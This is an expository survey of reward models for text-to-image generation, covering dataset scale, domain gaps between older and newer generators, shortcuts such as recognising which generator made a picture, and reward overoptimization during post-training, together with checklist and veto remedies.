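Using eight times as much data raised accuracy by about two percentage points. Switching the backbone from CLIP to BLIP with the largest dataset raised it by about the same amount. With 6,399 test comparisons, sampling error is roughly one percentage point either way, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues took the trend as a reason to collect more data, and the datasets that followed were several times larger.

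Developers want a better generator, and a reward model's accuracy on old pictures measures that only indirectly. In 2026, Ban and colleagues tested the effect on a generator directly. They post-trained FLUX.2-dev against versions of their Arena reward model trained on different numbers of votes, using the same automatic checks each time, and compared the results with the original FLUX.2-dev on 1,000 prompts.

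| Votes seen by the reward model | Wins against the original generator |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 53.7% |
| About 100,000 | 60.7% |
| About 500,000 | 61.1% |
| About 5.6 million | 64.2% |

At face value, the first 100,000 votes provided three quarters of the gain over 50%. The next 400,000 added 0.4 points, and the last 5.1 million added 3.1 points. At five cents a vote, the first 100,000 would cost $5,000 and the last 5.1 million $255,000. A university group would have good reason to stop at 100,000, while a company competing for the top of a leaderboard might pay for the rest.

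But the flat stretch in the middle may not be real. With 1,000 prompts, each win rate is uncertain by about three points either way, and a steady gain of about 3.6 points for every tenfold increase in votes would fit all four results within that margin. Ban and colleagues also ran each experiment with one random seed and reported the best of five generator checkpoints, chosen on the same 1,000 prompts. Another run could easily move the two middle results apart or reverse their order.

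The low result for 10,000 votes partly reflects the length of training. The smaller reward models were checkpoints from a single training run, which went through the votes once in batches of about 1,000, so the 10,000-vote model had received only about ten updates. Several passes over the same votes might have produced a much better model.

Finally, a VLM, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged the pictures, and the choice of judge matters more than some of these differences. Under Gemini, the generator trained with the full Arena reward model won 64.2% of comparisons, and one trained the same way with PickScore won 58.1%. When GPT-5.4 judged the same generators, PickScore's won 61.1% and Arena's won 56.1%, even though the Arena reward model was trained on nearly ten times as many comparisons. PickScore was trained on fewer than 600,000, all of pictures from 2023.

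### Getting by with a filtered fraction

If many comparisons are near-ties or mistakes, a developer might do as well with a small, clean selection. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, kept 5,000 of about 850,000 pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2. They gave each pair a value,

value = score gap + 0.5 × prompt quality + 0.5 × prompt novelty,

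and kept the pairs with the highest values. The score gap is the difference between the two pictures' PickScores. A language model rated prompt quality, and novelty grows with a prompt's distance from similar prompts.

They then post-trained Stable Diffusion XL on the selection by DPO. Human raters preferred the resulting model's pictures 54.8% of the time, against 37.0% for a version trained on all the pairs. Training took 18 GPU-hours instead of 1,760. The choice of pairs mattered as well as the number, since in tests on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 random selections did worse and pairs with small score gaps did worst of all. Results improved as the selection grew to 5,000 pairs and then declined.

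This greatly reduces computing but not labeling, because PickScore itself was trained on the Pick-a-Pic choices. The comparison is also not fully controlled, because the full-data model was an existing release, while Yang and colleagues used their own training settings for the small selection. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) describes an even smaller selection, the 500 pictures in Pick-a-Pic v2 that score highest on a preference metric, which also has to be drawn from the full dataset.

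*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the results of training on fully human-labeled data with a quarter of the human labels. It fills in the rest with synthetic labels and uses the human ones to correct the synthetic labels' systematic errors.

A developer could also filter pairs before paying annotators, by scoring them with an old reward model and sending out only those with a large score gap. This would probably work well for DPO, which benefits from clear examples. It would be much less useful for training a new reward model, because the old one can already order those pairs. Human labels add the most on pairs the old model gets wrong or can't separate.

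## Why a reward model fits the generators it was trained on

The best-known figures for the domain gap are drops of 14 to 19 percentage points from an older test set to a newer one, but much of each drop comes from the newer test being harder. In comparisons that account for the difference in difficulty, the gap ranges from zero to about ten points, depending on the backbone and the datasets.

### Old pairs in training, new pairs in use

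Training minimizes a reward model's average loss over the pairs in its dataset, but a developer who post-trains a newer generator needs the loss to be low on that generator's pairs. If the old generators never made a certain kind of picture, training never corrected the model's scores for it. Those scores depend on whichever features separated preferred pictures from rejected ones in the old pairs.

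A reward model that mostly learned to detect mangled hands has little basis for ranking images from a newer generator that draws hands properly. The old labels are still correct, so a developer can keep them and add comparisons of newer images.

Labels go out of date if people change their minds about what looks good. Viewers might once have picked a smooth, glossy portrait over a plain one, and later come to see the gloss as a sign of a generated picture. A reward model trained on the earlier choices would still score the glossy portrait higher, and more labels from that period wouldn't help. Statisticians call a change in the inputs covariate shift, and a change in the right answers for the same inputs concept shift. Having new annotators relabel old pairs would help tell the two apart, because covariate shift alone wouldn't change those labels.

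Annotators for two datasets can label the same pair of images differently because their instructions differ, even if nobody's taste has changed. Ma and colleagues told HPDv3's annotators not to judge only by how well an image matched its prompt, and to ignore image size. The guidelines for earlier datasets set other priorities.

### Recognizing the generator

A reward model can also do well in training by learning which generator made a picture. Suppose generator A beats generator B in 80% of a dataset's pairs. A scorer that recognizes only A's style could score every picture by A 1.39 higher than every picture by B, which corresponds to an 80% chance of A winning. Its accuracy would be 80%, and its average loss would be 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing. It would give any two pictures by A equal scores, so its accuracy on those pairs would be 50%.

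Most A–B pairs push training toward this shortcut, whereas only a few contain a fault such as a sixth finger. Real reward models surely learn more than style, but any part of the score that depends on the generator's identity is useless for choosing between two pictures from the same generator. Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning both require that kind of choice. A new generator's scores will also depend partly on whether its pictures happen to look like A's or B's.

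The shortcut also makes accuracy depend on how the researchers paired the pictures:

accuracy = 80% × (share of pairs from different generators) + 50% × (share from one generator).

In MHP, 80% of pairs compare different generators, so this scorer would reach 74%. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) uses recent generators, and only 42.6% of its pairs compare different ones. The scorer would reach 63% on that benchmark, a loss of 11 points, even if A and B were the only generators in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues report that MPS, the reward model they trained on MHP, reaches 74.2% accuracy on its test set. The similarity to the scorer's 74% is a coincidence, since the 80% win rate is invented, but it means that overall accuracy can't rule out the shortcut.

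Reporting accuracy separately for same-generator pairs helps show whether a reward model relies on generator identity, but those pairs are also harder to judge. On the text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, the VLM judge Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of different-generator pairs and 70.4% of same-generator pairs. Qwen3-VL-32B, a smaller open model, agreed on 71.0% and 59.1%. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the finer distinctions that same-generator pairs require. A reward model's accuracy would have to fall clearly more than these judges' did before reliance on generator identity became the likely cause. Researchers have measured the effect of generator identity more directly in video benchmarks.

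HPDv3 does little to prevent the shortcut. Ma and colleagues describe pairing outputs from different generators, except in the Midjourney choices. Every generator in the test set is also in the training set except CogView4 and PixArt-Σ, which have 400 pictures each. HPSv3's accuracy on HPDv3 is therefore mostly its accuracy on pictures from generators it was trained on.

### The falls from HPDv2 to HPDv3

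Ma and colleagues tested eight scoring models on four datasets. CLIP was not trained on preference data, and the Aesthetic Score Predictor rates an image without using the prompt.

| Model | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | Change, HPDv2 to HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% | −16.5 |
| Aesthetic Score Predictor | 57.4% | 56.8% | 76.8% | 59.9% | −16.9 |
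| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% | −15.4 |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% | −14.2 |
| HPS | 61.2% | 66.7% | 77.6% | 63.8% | −13.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% | −18.0 |
| MPS | 67.5% | 63.1% | 83.5% | 64.3% | −19.2 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% | −8.5 |

Most of what PickScore and HPSv2 had learned from preference labels still helped on HPDv3. PickScore's lead over CLIP grew from 14.7 points on HPDv2 to 17.0 on HPDv3, and HPSv2's lead shrank only from 18.2 to 16.7. CLIP's drop is hard to explain by the usual account that older reward models fail on HPDv3 because they never saw generators such as FLUX.1-dev. CLIP had no old comparisons to overfit, yet its score fell by 16.5 points from HPDv2 to HPDv3, more than PickScore's did.

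HPSv2's accuracy falls almost as much on older generators as on newer ones. It is 83.3% on HPDv2, 65.3% on HPDv3, and 65.7% on ImageReward's test set, which consists of older Stable Diffusion pictures. HPDv2 is an easy test because some of its generators differ greatly in quality and ten people ranked each group of images. Even HPSv3, which was trained on nearly all of HPDv3's generators, was 8.5 points less accurate on HPDv3 than on HPDv2.

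CLIP's fall reflects more than the difficulty of the test, however. Its accuracy of 48.6% on HPDv3 is slightly worse than guessing, so its score no longer seems related to people's choices there. Newer pictures may have caused this, and reward models built on CLIP could have inherited some of the weakness. But HPDv3 also contains pictures from old generators such as GLIDE and Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a single accuracy figure for the whole test set doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated on the newer pictures.

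### Separating a harder test from a domain gap

A better comparison uses two copies of the same backbone, one trained on old pairs and one on new pairs. Write acc(old, new) for the accuracy of the old-trained copy on the new test. The fall then splits into two parts:

acc(old, old) − acc(old, new) = [acc(old, old) − acc(new, new)] + [acc(new, new) − acc(old, new)].

The first bracket reflects how much harder the new test is for a model trained on similar data. The second is the domain gap, the accuracy that the copy trained on the old data loses because it hasn't seen the new kind of pair.

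Ma and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter VLM behind HPSv3 on HPDv2 alone, and it scored 82.3% on HPDv2 and 66.6% on HPDv3. When they trained it on the full mix, which includes HPDv3, it scored 76.9% on HPDv3. Of the original 15.7-point drop between the two datasets, 10.3 points are therefore due to the domain gap, and the remaining 5.4 are due to HPDv3 being harder.

CLIP and a smaller VLM were also trained on the full mix, but the new data did not improve CLIP's accuracy. The table shows accuracy on HPDv3, where HPSv2 represents CLIP trained on HPDv2.

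| Backbone | Trained on HPDv2 | Trained on the full mix |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| 7-billion-parameter VLM | 66.6% | 76.9% |

A larger backbone and newer data together added more than 11 points, but neither helped much alone. By the definition above, CLIP has no domain gap on HPDv3, because training on HPDv3 didn't improve its accuracy there. CLIP may be too weak to learn from the new pairs. The training settings could also be the reason, since Ma and colleagues used the same ones for every backbone. The smaller VLM, with 2 billion parameters, reached only 66.3% on HPDv3 and 57.9% on ImageReward's test set, where CLIP reached 62.4%. This suggests that the settings suited the largest model best.

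The 10.3-point difference for the larger VLM is probably an upper estimate of the effect of changing generators, because the training sets differ in other ways too. The full mix has 1.5 million pairs, nearly twice as many as HPDv2, and the labels in HPDv3's training and test sets come from the same annotation process. Such differences can matter even when the generators are similar. In Ma and colleagues' other training runs, the same VLM reached 70.6% on the Pick-a-Pic test after training on Pick-a-Pic, but 64.4% after training on ImageReward's data. Both datasets consist mainly of pictures from Stable Diffusion and its relatives, so much of that six-point gap must come from the prompts, the labelers or the amount of data.

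The original PickScore does almost as well on MHP as a model with the same architecture trained on MHP, even though about a third of MHP's pictures came from Kolors, a generator absent from PickScore's training data. PickScore got 69.52% on the MHP test. When Zhang and colleagues trained its architecture on their nearly 900,000 new pairs, accuracy rose to 70.65%. Adding a layer that combines picture and prompt features raised it by another 3.5 points, so the architecture limited accuracy more than the training data did.

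HPSv2 transferred to MHP much less well than PickScore did. In Zhang and colleagues' results, HPSv2's lead over CLIP fell from 12.1 points on HPDv2 to 1.8 on MHP, while PickScore's fell from 8.6 to 5.8. This looks like a real domain gap, but the leads are rough because published figures for the same model on the same test can differ. On HPDv2, Zhang and colleagues list CLIP at 71.2% and Ma and colleagues at 65.1%, perhaps because they used different versions.

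### Prompts, label filters and resolution

New datasets usually bring new prompts, which can change accuracy even if the generators stay the same. The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* breaks down judges' accuracy by the source of the text-to-image prompts. Every judge scored between 47% and 66% on prompts from WISE, which require knowledge about the world, while the top judges scored 73–74% on prompts from OneIG-Bench. HPDv3's mix of prompts also differs from HPDv2's and includes VLM-written descriptions of photographs. CLIP reads at most 77 tokens, or word pieces, so it would miss the end of a long description.

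Filtering labels can have an even larger effect. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had three experts relabel GenAI-Bench, a set of about 1,700 human comparisons of generated images, and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed with the original label. On the filtered set, PickScore's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 79.2% and HPSv3's from 70.9% to 81.0%. The filter removed close comparisons as well as wrong labels. The reward models and generators were unchanged, yet the gain was about as large as the domain gap measured for the VLM on HPDv3.

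Resizing can also hide faults in pictures from newer generators. HPSv3 resizes training pictures to 448 pixels, and the standard version of its CLIP competitor uses 224, while many recent generators produce 1,024. A blemish 20 pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel picture shrinks to about nine pixels at 448 and four at 224. An annotator looking at the full-size picture may therefore reject it for a fault that is barely visible in the reward model's input. Older generators made smaller pictures with larger faults, so resizing hid less.

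A clean experiment would run the same prompts through some older and some newer generators at the same resolution. The same annotators would judge both sets of images under the same instructions, with equal numbers of votes per pair and one rule for dropping uncertain pairs. Both sets would have the same share of pairs in which both images come from one generator. The researchers would train one copy of a backbone on the old pairs and another on an equal number of new pairs, then test each copy on both sets. They would also need to match the test pairs by how often annotators agreed, and to hold some new generators out of training, since a reward model in use will soon have to score images from generators that no dataset covers.

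### Detail that the prompt doesn't mention

Some of the trouble with newer pictures may come from how CLIP and BLIP work. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that both give unreasonably low scores to richly detailed pictures, and that reward models built on them inherit the fault. A prompt such as "a cabin in the snow" leaves out most of what a good picture shows. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, so anything beyond the caption dilutes the match. They approximate the score as

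CLIP score ≈ shared information / √(information in the prompt × information in the picture).

Suppose a prompt contains 10 units of information. A plain picture that conveys 9 of them and contains 16 units in total scores 9/√(10 × 16), or 0.71. A richer picture that conveys all 10 and contains 40 in total scores 10/√(10 × 40), or 0.50, although it follows the prompt better. The formula is only an analogy, because CLIP compares two learned lists of numbers and doesn't calculate information. But it suggests why scores could stop reflecting quality as generators improve. Once a picture matches its prompt, further detail increases only the denominator.

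To test this, Ba and colleagues had a language model write richer versions of 360,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts, then used recent generators to make a new picture from each. They ranked the new picture above both original ones. The table compares accuracy on the original human choices with accuracy on the added comparison.

| Model | Chosen picture over rejected one | New picture over chosen one |
|---|---|---|
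| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| Ba and colleagues' combined model | 66.4% | 100% |

CLIP and ImageReward do worse on the new pictures, as the argument predicts. HPSv2 and PickScore, which are also built on CLIP, do slightly better on them, so preference training seems to have corrected much of the fault. This evidence is limited because the new pictures were ranked by how they were made rather than by asking people. A reward model would lose points for agreeing with people in any case where they would have preferred the original.

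The 100% result is suspicious because people rarely agree so completely about pictures, but a scorer that could detect the recent generators' output would get every one of these pairs right. On the choices that people actually made, the new model was more than eight points less accurate than PickScore, which was trained on Pick-a-Pic. The new model's perfect score could therefore come largely from the generator-identity shortcut.

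A test on a generator somewhat supports the complaint about plain CLIP. Ba and colleagues trained a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 to raise its CLIP score, and the pictures became simpler. A detail measure based on JPEG compression fell from 313 to 280, and an automatic aesthetic score from 6.29 to 5.18.

### Results on recent generators

The generators in Multimodal RewardBench 2 range from Stable Diffusion 3.5 to GPT-image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Hu and colleagues paid professional annotators $85 an hour, had three of them judge each pair, and dropped pairs without a clear preference. On the 1,000 text-to-image pairs that remained, the annotators agreed 95.3% of the time, so noisy labels can't explain low scores. The pairs are unusually hard for models, however, because before human annotation Hu and colleagues had nine VLMs judge every pair and discarded those on which at least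 90% of the verdicts matched.

ImageReward reached 54.0% on these pairs, HPSv2 54.7%, PickScore 58.6% and HPSv3 60.2%. *VIEScore2* (2026) later reported similar scores, 53.0% for ImageReward and 57.4% for PickScore. Hu and colleagues call training on earlier generators "one plausible explanation" for the low scores. The scores alone don't establish this, because models with no preference training did no better. CLIP reached 51.0%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a VLM about the same size as HPSv3, reached 50.4%.

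Kan and colleagues provide stronger evidence by testing many models on both this benchmark and GenAI-Bench, which dates from 2024 and covers older generators.

| Model | GenAI-Bench | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 68.8% | 55.0% | −13.8 |
| PickScore | 70.0% | 57.6% | −12.4 |
| HPSv3 | 70.9% | 60.2% | −10.7 |
| UnifiedReward-9B | 69.2% | 57.9% | −11.3 |
| UnifiedReward-Think-9B | 72.8% | 65.5% | −7.3 |
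| Qwen3.5-9B, no preference training | 63.3% | 66.3% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no preference training | 73.9% | 74.4% | +0.5 |

"No preference training" means that nobody had trained the model specifically to judge pictures. The two general VLMs did at least as well on the newer benchmark as on the older one, while every reward model in the table lost between 7 and 14 points, so the newer benchmark isn't harder for every model. Its filter removed pairs that general VLMs find easy, which should, if anything, have lowered their scores the most.

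UnifiedReward-9B, a reward model for several image and video tasks, is the most informative case because it can be compared with its own backbone, Qwen3.5-9B. Preference training raised the backbone's accuracy by 5.9 points on the older benchmark and lowered it by 8.4 on the newer one, as would be expected if the model had fit to old generators. But part of the loss may come from a difference in reasoning, because Kan and colleagues asked the general VLMs to reason step by step before choosing. UnifiedReward-Think, which also reasons first, gained 9.5 points on the older benchmark and lost only 0.8 on the newer one. The benchmarks also differ in their prompts and probably in their share of same-generator pairs, so the table can't isolate the effect of newer generators.

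Newer training images didn't help HPSv3 much here. It beat PickScore by 2.6 points in Kan and colleagues' test, but with 1,000 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about three points either way. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) did slightly better with far less data. It trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write out its reasons before scoring, using about 50,000 text-to-image pairs from HPDv3 and another public dataset, and the model reached 62.3%. The same method reached 64.2% with a newer backbone, Qwen3-VL-8B. Old labels evidently contain more useful information than earlier reward models extracted.

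Whether a model is given the pictures together or separately also affects the comparison. General VLMs are usually given both at once, while most reward models score each one alone. When *VIEScore2* had GPT-5.6-terra, a recent general VLM, score the pictures separately, its accuracy was 61.4%, only four points above PickScore's. It gave both pictures the same score in 285 of the 1,000 pairs, and each tie counted as half right. Some of the advantage of VLM judges over old reward models therefore comes from comparing pictures directly, which is less convenient when a developer has thousands of rollouts to score.

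### From making pictures to editing them

Image editing changes the reward model's task as well as the pictures it scores. The generator receives a source picture and an instruction, such as "remove the lamp", and should leave everything else alone. An ordinary text-to-image reward model receives only the text and the result, so it could give a high score to a beautiful room in which the lamp is gone but the person on the sofa has a different face. More text-to-image labels would not fix this, because the model still would not receive the source picture.

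*EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore collected a new dataset of more than 200,000 pairs and trained a VLM that takes the source picture, the instruction and the edited picture as input. The team gathered 9,557 instructions with source pictures, mostly from existing editing benchmarks, and made 12 edits for each with six generators. Trained annotators rated seven of the 12 from 1 to 4 on instruction following and on visual quality. Seven edits form 21 pairs, and 21 × 9,557 is 200,697, so the pairs appear to come from only about 67,000 rated edits.

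Annotators agreed more on how well an edit followed the instruction (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67) than on its visual quality (0.60). An alpha of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The two ratings can also conflict. When two edits tied overall but one followed the instruction better and the other looked better, Wu, Jiang and colleagues added the pair to the training data twice, with opposite labels.

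On the single-image editing pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, Hu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 67.2% for EditReward and 57.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base VLM they say it is built on. Qwen3-VL-32B, a general VLM more than four times as large, reached 66.4%. *VIEScore2* lists PickScore at 57.4% on the benchmark's full set of editing pairs, the same as on the text-to-image pairs. The roughly ten-point difference between PickScore and EditReward is only a rough guide to the value of editing labels, because EditReward also has a much larger backbone and can see the source picture.

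## How the gap widens while a generator is being trained

A domain gap can also open within a single training run. Post-training changes the generator's pictures with every update, but the reward model usually stays the same, so scores that were reliable at the start can become unreliable by the end. Training also favors whatever the reward model overrates, so the new pictures aren't a random sample of unfamiliar ones.

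### Why training finds the reward model's errors

Reinforcement learning repeatedly generates pictures, scores them and updates the generator, so each round starts from the generator that the last one changed. After enough rounds, most pictures may have a look that was rare in the original generator's output and absent from the human comparisons.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, show how much a scoring error can matter. Suppose two pictures are equally likely at the start. Under the best solution to the usual objective, with its penalty β for moving away from the original generator, the first becomes more likely than the second by a factor of

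e^((score of first − score of second) / β).

Suppose two pictures are equally good, but the reward model scores the first picture one point too high. With a KL penalty of weight β, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of generating the first picture rather than the second by e^(1/β), which is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A larger β reduces the effect of scoring errors, but it also limits real improvement.

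Random errors also waste some of the training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat a score as true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the real share of any gain in score is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

80% of the gain is real when quality has a standard deviation of 1 and noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If training makes the pictures for each prompt more alike, so that the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.5, the real share falls to 50%. *HPSv3++* (2026) proposes giving the reward model the training step as an extra input. In one training run it reports, the spread of HPSv3's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82. Similar pictures should get similar scores, so this doesn't prove that HPSv3 became less accurate. But many training methods divide scores by their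 spread, so a smaller spread magnifies the remaining differences, including noise.

Noise of this kind slows improvement but can't make pictures worse. Quality can fall while the score rises only if the errors grow as the pictures change. For example, a reward model may have learned from old comparisons that people prefer more texture. That rule could work well on those pictures and still give high scores to pictures with far more texture than anyone would like. When *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore, the pictures gained texture, often to excess. Training on HPSv2 instead increased fine detail and changed the light and shadow. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, a generator trained on HPSv3 for 500 steps was given a prompt for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. It added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3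 still scored the picture highly.

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in language models. They used a large reward model in place of people, had it label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. As they optimized a language model against a small reward model, the large model's score rose and then fell. It followed

true reward = d × (a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, and a and b are fitted constants. By this formula, the whole gain disappears once d is 2.7 times as large as it was at the peak. Without a penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates, so a run that peaked after 60 updates would be back where it started after about 160. The formula may not carry over to image generators, but they show the same pattern. In *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided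 Diffusion Post-Training* (2026), one method's reward kept rising after a separate HPSv3 score had begun to fall.

The training algorithm can also lower quality during training, so a decline isn't always the reward model's fault. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) point out that qualities the reward doesn't measure can drift, and that noisy updates change them at random. With the same reward, the popular algorithm Flow-GRPO eventually produced grid-like patterns, while their less noisy method never did.

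The standard protection is a penalty for moving away from the original generator. In experiments by Gao et al., this penalty had about the same effect on true reward as stopping early. He et al. apply it only to the roughly 10% of pictures whose scores seem least trustworthy, those that rank much higher under the reward being optimized than under ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor.

### Four rewards and one shared fault

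Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared the side effects of different rewards. They trained Janus-Pro, a generator that builds pictures token by token instead of removing noise, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

- HPSv2
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are there
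- ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together

Training with HPSv2 as the reward produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that followed the prompt less well, and the measurements began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training with Grounding DINO and ORM produced simple scenes built around the requested objects, with lower aesthetic scores. The combined reward gave steadier gains, but the colors were still oversaturated. PickScore did not rise consistently in any run, even when the HPSv2 score was climbing. PickScore and HPSv2 both predict human preference, so much of the gain in the HPSv2 score was probably specific to HPSv2.

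All four rewards also left structural faults in the pictures, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs in which one picture had such a fault and the other didn't. With ties counted as half right, ImageReward scored the clean picture higher 68% of the time, UnifiedReward 65%, Grounding DINO 58%, ORM 56%, and HPSv2 53%, which is no better than guessing.

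HPSv2's CLIP backbone, which processes a small copy of each picture, may have missed the distortions. Old or scarce labels are a weaker explanation. ImageReward was trained on far fewer comparisons than HPSv2 and did better, and HPSv2's annotators were told to rank an undistorted picture above a distorted one, so the labels should have contained the necessary information.

As a remedy, Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward, which scores a picture by the probability that a general VLM answers "no" when asked whether the picture contains unrealistic artifacts. They used about 200 labeled pictures, solely to improve the wording of the question. ArtifactReward gave the clean picture the higher score in 80% of the pairs.

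The table shows overall scores on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o graded the pictures for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics.

| Training reward | Janus-Pro 1B | Janus-Pro 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.469 |
| HPSv2 | 0.359 | 0.451 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.380 | 0.488 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.379 | 0.516 |
| All three | 0.401 | 0.523 |

HPSv2 alone improved the small generator despite its side effects, but made the larger one slightly worse. One likely reason is that a better generator has less to gain from a crude reward and more to lose. Adding ArtifactReward helped in every case, mainly by making pictures more realistic, though it lowered their aesthetic scores. Adding the object detector to HPSv2 helped the larger generator more than adding ArtifactReward did. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that combining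 rewards delayed reward hacking, but that long training could still cause it, so developers still needed to stop training early.

### Preference alone on FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4

Arena tested the same problem on much stronger generators. Ban and colleagues first trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference score alone, from either their own reward model or PickScore. At its best checkpoint, the version trained on the Arena reward model won 50.7% of comparisons with the original generator, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash. The PickScore version won 46.1%. The rewards kept rising, but quality leveled off and then fell. The Arena version's pictures still looked at least as attractive as the original's, but both versions left out more and more of what the prompt asked for.

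Ideogram 4 did far worse, with win rates of 26.6% for the Arena reward model and 33.4% for PickScore. These runs combined the preference reward with a reward for correct text, which Ban and colleagues added after finding that training damaged the generator's ability to write text in pictures. Ideogram 4 also started with a much higher leaderboard score than FLUX.2-dev, about 1,204 points against 1,133, so it may have had more quality to lose. The training settings differed too, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the two generators.

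A single score makes this kind of failure easy. If improving the lighting raises a picture's score more than adding a missing object does, training will tend to improve the lighting.

### Checklists and vetoes

Ban and colleagues therefore added a checklist for each prompt, following a method from *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026). A language model turned each of the 10,000 training prompts into an average of about 18 yes-or-no questions, such as "Are there moons in the image?" If the answer was no, any question about the moons' position also counted as failed. A VLM answered the questions during training, and the reward was the share answered "yes".

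The checklist led the generator to add things the prompt hadn't asked for. One prompt asked for toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the generator added a solid wooden horse, which made the toy easier to recognize. A second checklist discouraged such additions by asking about unrequested objects and changes of style, but when it was applied to every prompt, the generator also dropped harmless background detail. Ban and colleagues had a language model sort the prompts by how much freedom they left, and used the second checklist only for the 31% that the model classed as strict.

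Ban and colleagues then inspected 205 failures of the best resulting generator and found two recurring faults. Some pictures contained garbled text or text that the prompt hadn't requested. Others drifted toward photorealism when the prompt asked for a different style, such as a storybook illustration. They built a detector for each fault. The photorealism detector compares the new picture with one the original generator made from the same prompt.

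When a detector finds a fault, it cancels any positive preference score:

adjusted score = preference score − max(preference score, 0).

Preference scores are scaled so that 0 is average. A faulty picture that scores 1.5 drops to 0, while one that scores −0.3 keeps its score, and passing the test adds nothing to a picture's score. When Ban and colleagues instead gave points for passing, the win rate with the Arena reward model was only 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto. This was probably because the generator could raise its reward by satisfying the detectors without making better pictures.

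The table shows how often each version of FLUX.2-dev beat the original, according to two VLM judges.

| Training reward | Arena model, Gemini | PickScore, Gemini | Arena model, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| Preference and first checklist | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| Preference and both checklists | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |
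| Preference, both checklists and veto | 63.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0% | 62.6% | 57.2% | 62.3% |

The first checklist reached only 36.6% under Gemini and produced washed-out pictures when used without a preference score. The two kinds of reward worked well together, but neither was enough alone.

The veto changed which comparisons the generator won more than it changed how many it won. The version with the veto did better on text and faithfulness to the prompt, while the version without it did better on composition. The version without the veto clearly lost on 204 prompts and the version with it on 234, but only 92 prompts were clear losses for both. Averaging the two generators' weights combined some of their strengths.

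In live, blind human voting, this averaged version of FLUX.2-dev scored 69 Elo points above the original. The version with both checklists but no veto gained 57, and the 12-point difference is within the margin of error. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining preference with the checklists. On Ideogram 4, the same combination, plus the reward for correct text, gained about 20 points.

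### How much the newer votes helped

With the full recipe, the version trained with PickScore leads the version trained with the Arena reward model by less than one point, averaged over two judges. The judges disagree about which is better. Gemini gives the Arena version 66.0% and the PickScore version 62.6%, while GPT-5.4 gives them 57.2% and 62.3%. PickScore was trained on choices from 2023, while the Arena model has far more and newer data and a much larger backbone, so the similar results suggest that old labels are still of some use on new generators.

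Sampling error is about 2.5 points either way on each figure, so it doesn't easily explain GPT-5.4's five-point difference. Gemini's verdicts also determined which checkpoints were used, which could favor whichever version Gemini rates higher. Human votes would be better evidence, but Ban and colleagues report one Elo score per stage, not separate scores for the two reward models.

Ideogram 4 gives a similarly mixed picture.

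| Training reward, plus the reward for correct text | Arena model, Gemini | PickScore, Gemini | Arena model, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.6% | 33.4% | 28.5% | 40.3% |
| Preference and first checklist | 40.1% | 52.4% | 57.9% | 45.1% |
| Preference and both checklists | 55.3% | 53.7% | 62.3% | 52.5% |

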